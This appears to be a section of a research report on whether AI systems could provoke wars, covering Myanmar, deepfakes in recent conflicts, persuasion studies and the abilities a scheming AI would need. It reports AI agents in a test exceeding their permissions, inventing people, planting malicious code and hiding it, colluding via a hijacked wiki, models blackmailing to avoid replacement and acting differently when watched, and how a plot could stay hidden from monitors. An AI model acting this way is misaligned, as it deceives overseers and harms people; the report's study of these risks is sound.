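Myanmar is the best-known case of social media contributing to mass killing, but nobody has measured its effect there the way Yanagizawa-Drott did for RTLM. In August 2017 the army began an offensive that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and that for most users Facebook was the internet. The mission judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

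The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that March that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more cautious in its report, where it called the role of social media significant and asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

Facebook paid the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. In its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR linked posts to violence but cautioned that the relationship was not fully understood. Facebook (2018) published the assessment and acknowledged its finding that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne".

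The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. It found clear evidence that the military had secretly run a coordinated campaign, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. This makes Facebook's effect harder to isolate, because the same organisation was spreading the propaganda and doing most of the killing. The army didn't need Facebook to order its soldiers to attack villages, so the campaign may have done more to make the public accept the attacks than to cause them.

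One episode closely resembles what a misaligned AI might try. In September 2017, Facebook Messenger messages in Myanmar warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, while other messages warned Muslims about Buddhist extremists. The New York Times later reported that military intelligence was behind the messages. The plot gave each side a reason to fear the other, like the double-sided attack in Johnson's essay. Civil society groups in Myanmar said the messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents. But the two communities did not go to war, even though the army was driving out the Rohingya at the time.

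In July 2014 a fabricated rape accusation against Muslim businessmen spread on Facebook, and the riots that followed in the city of Mandalay killed two people. The riots died down after the authorities imposed a curfew and blocked Facebook. Because the two measures began at about the same time, nobody can tell how much blocking Facebook helped.

### Evidence against large general effects

The largest experiments on social media have found small effects on political attitudes, or none. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, randomly changed what thousands of consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) showed users posts in chronological order for three months, which did not make them significantly more or less polarised. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced Facebook posts from like-minded sources by about a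 third, also with no measurable effect on polarisation. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, with little or no effect on hostility towards the other party.

These experiments are a weak test of whether social media can cause violence. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its platforms may have been less harmful than usual. An average over 20,000 people could also hide a large change in the three or four most likely to attack someone. And the participants' friends and neighbours kept using social media, so the experiments couldn't show what would happen if a whole town stopped. The Russian study could capture community-wide effects because it compared cities.

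In July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid a random group of Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to stay off the site for a week. About 100,000 people had died in a war there in the 1990s. The users who stayed off Facebook ended the week with a worse opinion of other ethnic groups than those who kept using it. The difference appeared mainly among people living in places with little ethnic diversity, perhaps because Facebook was one of the few places where they met anyone from another group. The experiment involved only a few hundred people and lasted one week, but it shows that social media does not always worsen ethnic hostility, even in a country with a recent war.

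More recent experiments suggest that the choice of posts people see can affect their political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts appeared in the feeds of about 1,250 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that turning on X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks made users' views on some issues more conservative, but did not significantly change their hostility towards the other party. Turning the feed off did not reverse the shift, partly because users kept following accounts they had discovered through it. The effects of an influence campaign could therefore outlast it, though neither experiment measured violence.

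Better communication doesn't consistently increase violence. Danning cites studies in which mobile phone coverage was associated with more violent collective action in Africa but fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq. Phones can help rebels organise, but can also help civilians report rebel activity.

### What else a civil war needs

Civil wars require more than hatred. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Once they allowed for income, ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war. The risk was higher in countries that were poor, populous, mountainous or politically unstable.

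They explain this by arguing that most of these wars were insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed groups fight from rural bases. A few hundred committed fighters can start an insurgency if the state cannot find and defeat them. Widespread grievances may help with recruitment, but many countries with angry minorities have no civil war. An insurgency also needs weapons, money, leaders and somewhere to hide.

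Fearon and Laitin may have underrated grievances as a cause of civil war. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) found that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel when the government excluded them from power, especially if they had recently lost it. Measures of ethnic diversity alone do not capture this exclusion. An instigator could exploit such a grievance but would find it hard to create one with social media posts.

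Massacres may depend on a different kind of state than insurgencies do. Straus attributes the Rwandan genocide mainly to an intense civil war, a long history of dividing people by ethnicity, and a state that could mobilise people in every locality. Rwanda's government was strong enough to stop much of the killing, but organised it instead. Violence on that scale depends on a state being unable or unwilling to prevent it.

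### What an outside instigator could add

In a tense society, an outside instigator could make existing hatred more dangerous. It could spread a rumour when a riot was already likely, or warn two communities about each other, as the messages in Myanmar did. It could also introduce extremists to each other, which VK may have done by accident. An AI system could hold separate conversations with thousands of people in their local language. That could replace some of the personal recruitment that mattered so much in Rwanda, though a chatbot can't physically threaten people at their homes.

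Foreign broadcasts can worsen hostility even when they aren't meant to. DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) found that extreme Croatian nationalists won more votes in Croatian villages that could receive Serbian public radio. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs, but they angered the Croats who overheard them. These villages were near the border with Serbia, which Croatia had recently fought, so their residents already had reason to be angry.

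The same efforts would probably achieve little in a calm society, and could backfire. Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism but reduced them where anti-Semitism had been low. In May 2016 Russian operatives used two fake Facebook groups to organise opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up on both sides and shouted at each other, but did not riot.

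Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country poorer than 90% of others had about an 18% chance of a civil war beginning within a decade, compared with about 1% for a country richer than 90% of others. If an instigator could raise either risk by a fifth, that would add 3.6 percentage points in the poor country but only 0.2 in the rich one. The Russian results suggest the gap could be even wider, because social media had no detectable effect on hate crime where nationalism was weak.

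An AI system might first try to make a calm society tense by feeding the same resentments for years. VK's effect on attitudes suggests that such a campaign could change some people's views, but they would still have no weapons, leaders or safe base. The police would also have years to notice the campaign. Where armed groups are already waiting for a chance, a forged order that kept the police in their barracks for one night could do more damage than millions of hateful posts, and the forger would have to deceive only a few officers.

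## What have AI-generated fakes done in wars and crises?

In the 16 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hackers broadcast forged orders from the presidents of both countries. Neither order had any known effect on the fighting. Images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered have since become much more common and convincing, but none is known to have led a government to start or widen a war.

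### Two forged presidents and a false explosion

On 16 March 2022 a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. It was posted on the website of the tabloid Segodnya, which blamed "enemy hackers", according to The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president*. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) says that hackers also ran the message along the bottom of the screen on the television channel Ukraine 24.

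The fake was poor. Fortune (2022) described Zelensky's head as crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. Ukrainians also had reason to expect it, because their government had warned of a fake surrender video two weeks earlier, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. Zelensky replied with his own video the same day, and Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the fake.

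The false address by Vladimir Putin on 5 June 2023 had a better voice and a more believable story. It announced martial law, a general mobilisation and an evacuation, claiming that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian border regions. An incursion was not absurd, because Ukrainian forces were attacking further south that day. Semafor found that the address aired on television and radio in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, all close to Ukraine. VOA (2023) reported that Mir radio, one of the hacked stations, said the intrusion lasted about 40 minutes. Regional officials told people that the hackers were "sowing panic", according to The Moscow Times (2023), and the Kremlin confirmed that Putin had made no such speech. No mass evacuation seems to have followed.

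The effect of a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon was easier to measure, because it showed up in the stock market. The picture first appeared on Facebook on 22 May 2023 and spread through Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including one belonging to the Russian state network RT. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3% and quickly recovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Dogwood reported that gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose, as they often do when investors are frightened. A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted a photograph of the blast.

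Local authorities debunked the picture within 20 minutes, according to the fact-checker Kertscher. That is fast for a rumour, but Schelling's most vulnerable missile force would have had to launch within 15 minutes.

### A genuine video in Gabon

Doubts can also spread about a real video. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad. His government then released a New Year's address to show that he was well. He looked stiff and blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, and the opposition politician Bruno Ben Moubamba called the video a deepfake. Experts consulted for Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) could not settle the question. The forensics researcher Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought the video was probably real. Later analysis found no sign of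 alteration, according to MIT Technology Review.

On 7 January 2019, a week after the broadcast, soldiers seized the national radio station in a coup attempt that failed within hours. Their leader said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, DW reported, and the plotters called it a "pitiful sight", according to City A.M.'s *Soldiers seize radio station in oil-rich Gabon in coup attempt* (2019). They would have had the same complaint about a real video of a visibly sick president, although people often cite the suspected deepfake as a cause of the coup attempt. The rumour that the video was fake may have added to the distrust, but months of official secrecy about Bongo's health probably did more.

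### India and Pakistan, 2025

India struck Pakistan on 7 May 2025 after a terrorist attack, and the two nuclear-armed states fought for several days. On 8 May a video appeared to show the Pakistani army's spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. The video's makers had apparently spliced invented remarks into a real news conference, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025). An account on X flagged the video the same day, but Alt News found that news outlets had already published the supposed admission, which they later deleted. The video circulated while missiles and drones were crossing the border (BOOM, 2025). ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) identified other false claims about the fighting that drew millions of views on X without any moderation.

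After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* reports that the newspaper had published no such article and that the page was apparently AI-generated. The Telegraph confirmed to Full Fact that the headline was not in its archives, according to *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*.

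Each of these fakes exaggerated the strength of one side's armed forces, which in the bargaining model is the more dangerous kind of lie about strength. Dar's speech came too late to affect the fighting, and he may have wanted a good quotation more than information about the air war. But the speech shows that a fake can reach a minister from social media without anyone checking the newspaper.

### Israel, Iran and the United States

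The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 brought many more AI fakes. An investigator at a digital forensics company told the BBC's fact-checking unit that it was the first conflict with generative AI "at scale", as quoted by PolitiFact. Supporters of both sides shared AI images. The most popular fake videos drew more than 100 million views in total, according to Sea and Job's summary of the BBC's findings.

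Some of the fakes that June could have affected whether people lived. Israel was warning residents of Tehran to leave areas it planned to bomb, but the warnings were often vague or sent in the middle of the night. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Alimardani and Rigot (2026), reports that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time. During an internet blackout, people had to guess which warnings were real. The study does not estimate how many people ignored a real warning or fled from a false one.

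The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within five days, a BBC journalist thought the war might have set a record for viral AI fakes, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. BBC Verify found fake videos and satellite images with hundreds of millions of views in total. TechBriefly (2026) reported that one fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, and that another showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire, at a time when residents feared real attacks. Governments and state media made some of these fakes, and people hoping to profit from the views made others.

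Several clips seemed to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* burning. American officials said on 1 March that no Iranian missile had come close to it. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, found that one clip came from a video game and had already been used to support a similar false claim in June 2025. Forgers don't always need AI, and putting a new caption on old footage can take even less work.

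### Doubting what is real

On the first day of that war, an American missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials there put the death toll at about 170. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Journalists and researchers then verified the photograph.

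Alimardani and Rigot argue that the Iranian government helped create this distrust by spending decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. In June 2025, some Iranians assumed that reports of civilian deaths were exaggerated until they saw the damage. The study also describes Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, although misspelled English is common on cheap textiles. These cases show how easily people can doubt a true picture, but not how many people were persuaded or whether any government acted differently.

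The liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, depends on such doubts. President Donald Trump's remarks on 15 March 2026 show why it is hard to detect. Trump correctly said that pictures of the burning carrier were fake. He also said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified footage of such boats apparently attacking two tankers. He called pictures of a large rally in Iran "totally AI generated", but *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) notes that several pro-government rallies had taken place and that many news organisations had run photographs of the crowds. Someone who heard only Trump's remarks could not have told which of his claims were accurate.

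*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured how well it works for politicians to dismiss true stories as misinformation. Across five experiments, 15,287 American adults read or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians no longer in office. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response that called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

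In the two experiments that tested both text and video, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when participants had read the story as text. In one of them, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising. When participants had watched a video instead, the claims raised support in only one of the two experiments, and only when the politician blamed opponents.

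The claims did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, so some participants may have wanted a reason to stay loyal more than they wanted the facts. A fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. The result for video may be out of date, because the researchers collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) also found in two experiments that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot one, but did make them doubt real videos.

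A domestic scandal is only loosely comparable to a decision about war, but general doubt about whether footage is real could still help a plotter who had already deceived a government by other means. If an AI system staged an attack and the accused state released genuine video proving its innocence, the public in the attacked country could dismiss the video as AI-generated. The same doubt would make the plotter's own forged videos less useful, so it favours deceptions that don't rely on pictures.

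### Warnings about a larger war

In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy first strike had begun. The essay's two precedents, the Zelensky and Putin fakes, are weak support because their targets exposed them quickly and no commander is known to have obeyed them. Dumbacher also fears that an AI intelligence system could raise a false alarm about a mobilisation or a dirty bomb. The chatbot report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 makes this second danger more credible, though the stakes were much lower.

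In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that AI fakes his own staff had made as a joke would fool most outsiders. His main concern was that leaders would lose confidence in digital information and find it harder to unite against an attacker, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A counter-intelligence official expected every source to become "increasingly suspect". A former State Department official said that the government had closed offices that had watched for foreign influence, and that analysts now had career reasons not to look.

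The grave photograph and the denied boats fit Bradley's concern better than any incident so far fits Dumbacher's, but nobody has shown that such doubts have weakened an alliance or encouraged an attack.

### Why have fakes had so little effect on leaders?

Governments have better sources than social media, which can help them identify fakes. Trump recalled seeing footage of a US carrier apparently burning and asking a general about it, who replied that nobody had fired a bullet at it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). If the story is accurate, the footage worried a president enough to make him check, and one call settled the matter. But the general could be certain because the ship was American. No general could have been as certain about what Iran's commanders were planning, and a forger trying to provoke a first strike would lie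 about those plans.

Good sources also help only if leaders consult them and believe them. Dar could have had someone check the Telegraph. On 7 March Trump told reporters that Iran had bombed the school in Minab, "based on what I've seen", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). The missile was American, and no government was better placed than the US government to find that out.

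Another likely reason is that hardly any of these fakes were made for leaders. The forged Zelensky addressed soldiers, the forged Putin addressed people near the border, and many of the 2026 clips were made for the general public. Most showed damage that had supposedly already happened, in wars already under way. To provoke a war, a forger would more likely need to convince a few officials that an attack was coming.

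If better sources protect leaders, a fake made specially for them should usually fail too. But if leaders have been safe mainly because few people have tried to fool them, the record is weak evidence of what would happen when somebody does. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because a government that caught a forgery in its intelligence files would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of any known success is therefore only mildly reassuring.

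### A fake from a trusted source

Everyone who exposed these fakes could see them, including a Bellingcat researcher, an account on X, a newspaper with its own archive and Zelensky himself. None of them would see a fake inside a classified report, and the accused government could not deny a video it did not know about. The secrecy that protects real sources would also protect a fake from this kind of checking.

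An invented example shows how much the channel matters. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to attack, and then see a video of its commanders giving the orders. On social media, such a video might appear 30% of the time before a real attack and, since anyone can make one, 20% of the time when no attack is coming. Seeing it there should raise their estimate only to about 7%. If it comes through a channel that would carry such a video 30% of the time before a real attack but only 1% of the time otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 61%, just above the 60% at which the leader in the earlier example had a reason to strike first.

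Once officials learn that forgers can get into the trusted source, they should trust it less. If it would supply a false video 5% of the time instead of 1%, the same video should raise their estimate only to about 24%. They would be harder to deceive but also slower to believe a real warning. The danger is greatest after a forger has got into the source but before anyone has noticed, because officials still trust it as much as before.

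Hackers have already taken over broadcasters, and impostors have used copied voices to call officials. Bradley expects AI agents to attack the American government's intelligence data, and said the government was working to protect it. An agent that altered the data before analysts saw it might mislead them without making a fake video.

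## What would an AI system need to be able to do?

An AI agent that altered intelligence before analysts saw it would still have only part of what conflict induction requires. To provoke a war, a system would need to:

- understand the leaders involved and what they fear from each other
- produce several pieces of false evidence that agree
- get that evidence into channels officials trust
- persuade particular people
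- coordinate many actions
- stay hidden for weeks.

By late 2026 researchers had tested persuasion far more thoroughly than the rest, mostly because it is easy to measure with paid volunteers.

### Understanding leaders and their rivalries

Some of the best public evidence that AI can model rivals comes from games. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and betray each other. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. To do this, it had to predict what other players would do and write messages that fitted its plans.

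Real crises are much harder to read than a game of Diplomacy. Diplomacy players all want the same thing and can see every piece on the board, but an AI system trying to exploit a crisis would have to guess what a president privately wants and which adviser the president trusts. Cicero's makers could also run as many practice games as they liked, while nobody can rehearse a real crisis between two governments. If Gartzke is right that even experts can't predict which crises become wars, an AI system couldn't either, unless it knew more than both sides because it could read both governments' secret messages.

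### False evidence that fits together

False intelligence often has to agree with other reports, and the forger may have to defend it under questioning, whereas a fake on social media usually only has to look right by itself.

An AI agent attempted something like this in July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had given agents a difficult hacking exercise and internet access, and had switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

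The agent told more lies to support its first one and tried to repair its story, but the maintainer, a single careful person, still refused. A forged invasion plan would be checked by a whole intelligence service with its own satellites and informants, and no public test has come close to that level of scrutiny.

### Getting into trusted channels

One option for an AI system is to hack a government's networks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the hackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. A system that made such mistakes while planting evidence could easily contradict itself.

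These abilities spread quickly to open models, which anyone can download. AISI found that recent open models do about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Once an open model runs on someone else's computers, its developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, according to CyberScoop. The centre described them as faster and cheaper than earlier attacks, but not new in kind. Nobody has publicly shown an AI system breaking into a missile-warning network or a classified intelligence database. Militaries usually keep these networks and databases off the internet, so success against ordinary companies is weak evidence that AI could breach them.

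A plotter could also reach officials through people who do not know who they are working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russian operators controlled the centre through a made-up woman called Mia Clark, and its local staff apparently believed their employer was genuine. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russians also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

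Placing stories in established news outlets seems to have worked better than running fake social media accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that such stories reached more people, and that operators boasted in reports to their superiors that a member of the European Parliament had replied. The operators had reason to impress their superiors, so the claim may be exaggerated.

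OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from one to six. None of the five in its first report, in 2024, scored above two, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the Russian operation it covers scored five. The top category is for operations that lead to a change in policy, some other concrete action or a call for violence, which is what a plot to start a war would need. However, AI contributed little to the higher score. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their bosses, while people did much of the research that made the operation's fake centre look real.

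False identities can also get someone inside an organisation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. But an AI system may not need to break in or apply for a job, because people inside may consult it themselves. The analyst in the Chinese ship incident gave a chatbot the intelligence and passed on what it wrote.

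### Persuading particular people

AI systems can now out-persuade the best human persuaders that researchers have recruited, at least in typed conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change volunteers' views on British policy questions in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than that.

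In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI models probably won by saying more. They answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, both of which would help a liar. Five to ten months later the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would not matter to a plotter who needed an order within the hour.

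Persuasion is much weaker outside a conversation devoted to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and the third used only the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

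Outside experiments, most people never start a conversation with a chatbot meant to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Even if each of those who replied had shifted by 21 points, the average across everyone targeted would have moved by less than 0.4 points. Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in which tailoring arguments to each person made little difference.

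Neither Hackenburg's experiments nor the eight-week study tested whether an AI could deceive a security official. The volunteers gave opinions on policy, whereas an official has to judge facts, such as whether a rival is fuelling its missiles. An official also has other sources to consult, knows that enemies lie and could start a war by mistake, while the volunteers risked nothing by changing their minds. An average shift across thousands of people is weak evidence of whether one official would act.

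Most of these differences make officials harder to deceive than volunteers, but some make them easier to deceive. Officials can't ignore an intelligence briefing the way voters can ignore a text message. A forged order may also work without any argument, because its recipient is already expected to follow orders.

In the closest test so far, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with an AI assistant to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. At several decisions, a coin flip secretly set which of two reasonable options the AI would favour. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time on these technical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked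 to justify their choices, 77% repeated the AI's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the AI.

The AI had less direct influence over the final recommendation to continue or end the programme. Its preference there shifted the result by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the earlier technical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An AI system that wanted to make a rival look threatening might therefore do better to influence which reports an analyst compares, and how much weight each gets, than to tell the analyst that an attack is coming.

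Still, this fell far short of deceiving an intelligence service. The AI argued honestly for options that were all defensible, and no one would die if the analysts were wrong. Intelligence analysts might resist an assistant much more strongly if its advice contradicted the evidence they had.

AI models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that had permission to lie. Models told to promote the theory substantially raised belief in it, and a later correction reversed the effect. A correction could therefore stop a plot that depended on deceiving officials for weeks.

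Expecting manipulation may also help people resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversations on 60 policy questions and found that chatbots were less persuasive when participants knew persuasion was the aim. Officials who already suspect a foreign plot might be similarly resistant, but they would have less reason to suspect their own AI assistant.

### Acting together without being noticed

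AI agents have already begun to cooperate in ways their developers did not authorise. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on their tasks. The agents also made an account that looked like the administrator's.

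*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2025) warns that thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory, could join online communities and make it look as if everyone agreed. This is a forecast, and the Russian research centre depended on far more human labour than such swarms would.

Provoking a war would also require more than passing messages. The system might have to give one government a false warning, watch how the other government reacted, and change its next lie within hours. The agents in these two incidents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and no government was reacting to them.

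The AISI agents did not stay hidden for long either. Their unauthorised activity ran from 25 July until 28 July, when security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had not set up live monitoring of the exercise, so the staff were relying on general security monitoring, and a well-designed monitor might have caught the agents sooner. In an ordinary online community, AI can go unnoticed for much longer. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts with invented life stories on a Reddit debating forum for about four months, against the forum's rules, before telling its moderators.

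A plot that uses more agents is harder to hide. If one agent has a 1% chance of exposure each day, it has an 81% chance of going undetected for three weeks. If ten agents each run that risk independently, and exposing one exposes the plot, the plot's chance of staying hidden that long falls to 12%. Real risks would not be independent, since one weakness in the monitoring could hide all ten. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder for people to oversee.

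### Able, but willing?

These tests mostly show what AI systems can do when somebody asks them to. The models that beat the debaters were following instructions to persuade, and people ran the influence campaigns. A misaligned AI would have to use such abilities for a purpose nobody gave it.

The AISI incident is more revealing because the agents used deception to finish the exercise without being told to deceive anyone. Errors in the instructions had made some versions of the exercise look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI has not determined whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even so, a system willing to invent people to complete a hacking exercise might do the same for a more dangerous task.

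In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Many of the models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. In a more contrived version, most cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 7% of those in which it said the situation was a test. This suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The scenarios gave the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, so the percentages don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use.

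Models also refuse some requests to mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But a model that refuses to mislead people at a user's request could still lie for its own reasons.

None of this evidence shows a model seeking a war. The agents in the AISI test were working to complete an exercise, and the models in the fictional companies acted to avoid replacement or to pursue the goals in their instructions. Simulated crises, in which models advise or command imaginary states, are closer to the subject, but a model may escalate in a game only because it plays badly.

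### Which ability is scarcest?

For an AI system outside government, access to trusted channels is the scarcest ability on the public evidence, closely followed by staying hidden after it gets in. Persuasion is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of persuading an official once its evidence arrives, but only a 5% chance of getting the evidence there. Its overall chance of success is 4%. Perfect persuasion would raise that to 5%, while doubling its chance of access would raise it to 8%.

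Governments could remove that obstacle by giving AI systems secret intelligence to summarise. A system inside a military network would still lack the ability to predict what two frightened governments will do. That ability may improve slowly even as others advance quickly. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but the historical record contains only a few hundred international crises, and nobody can rerun one to see what a different message would have done.

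A system with all six abilities would probably not need a war, because it could use them to escape its developer's control and gather resources quietly. Clymer's U3 is an exception because armies could still destroy its bases.

A weaker system might have more reason to try, especially if its developer was about to replace it. A system confined to a military network could still exaggerate a threat in the summaries that officers read every morning, even if it couldn't hack anything or hire anyone. It would need only access and persuasion, two of the six abilities, to start.

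## Do AI models escalate when they advise or command?

An AI system that officials consult could inflame a crisis without forging anything. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) imagines a staff officer at US European Command who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The model could describe three military options in detail, mention negotiations in one vague line, and leave out Russia's latest offer of talks. Every sentence might be true, as in Bismarck's edit of the Ems telegram, but the officer would pass on a more warlike set of choices than the facts justified.

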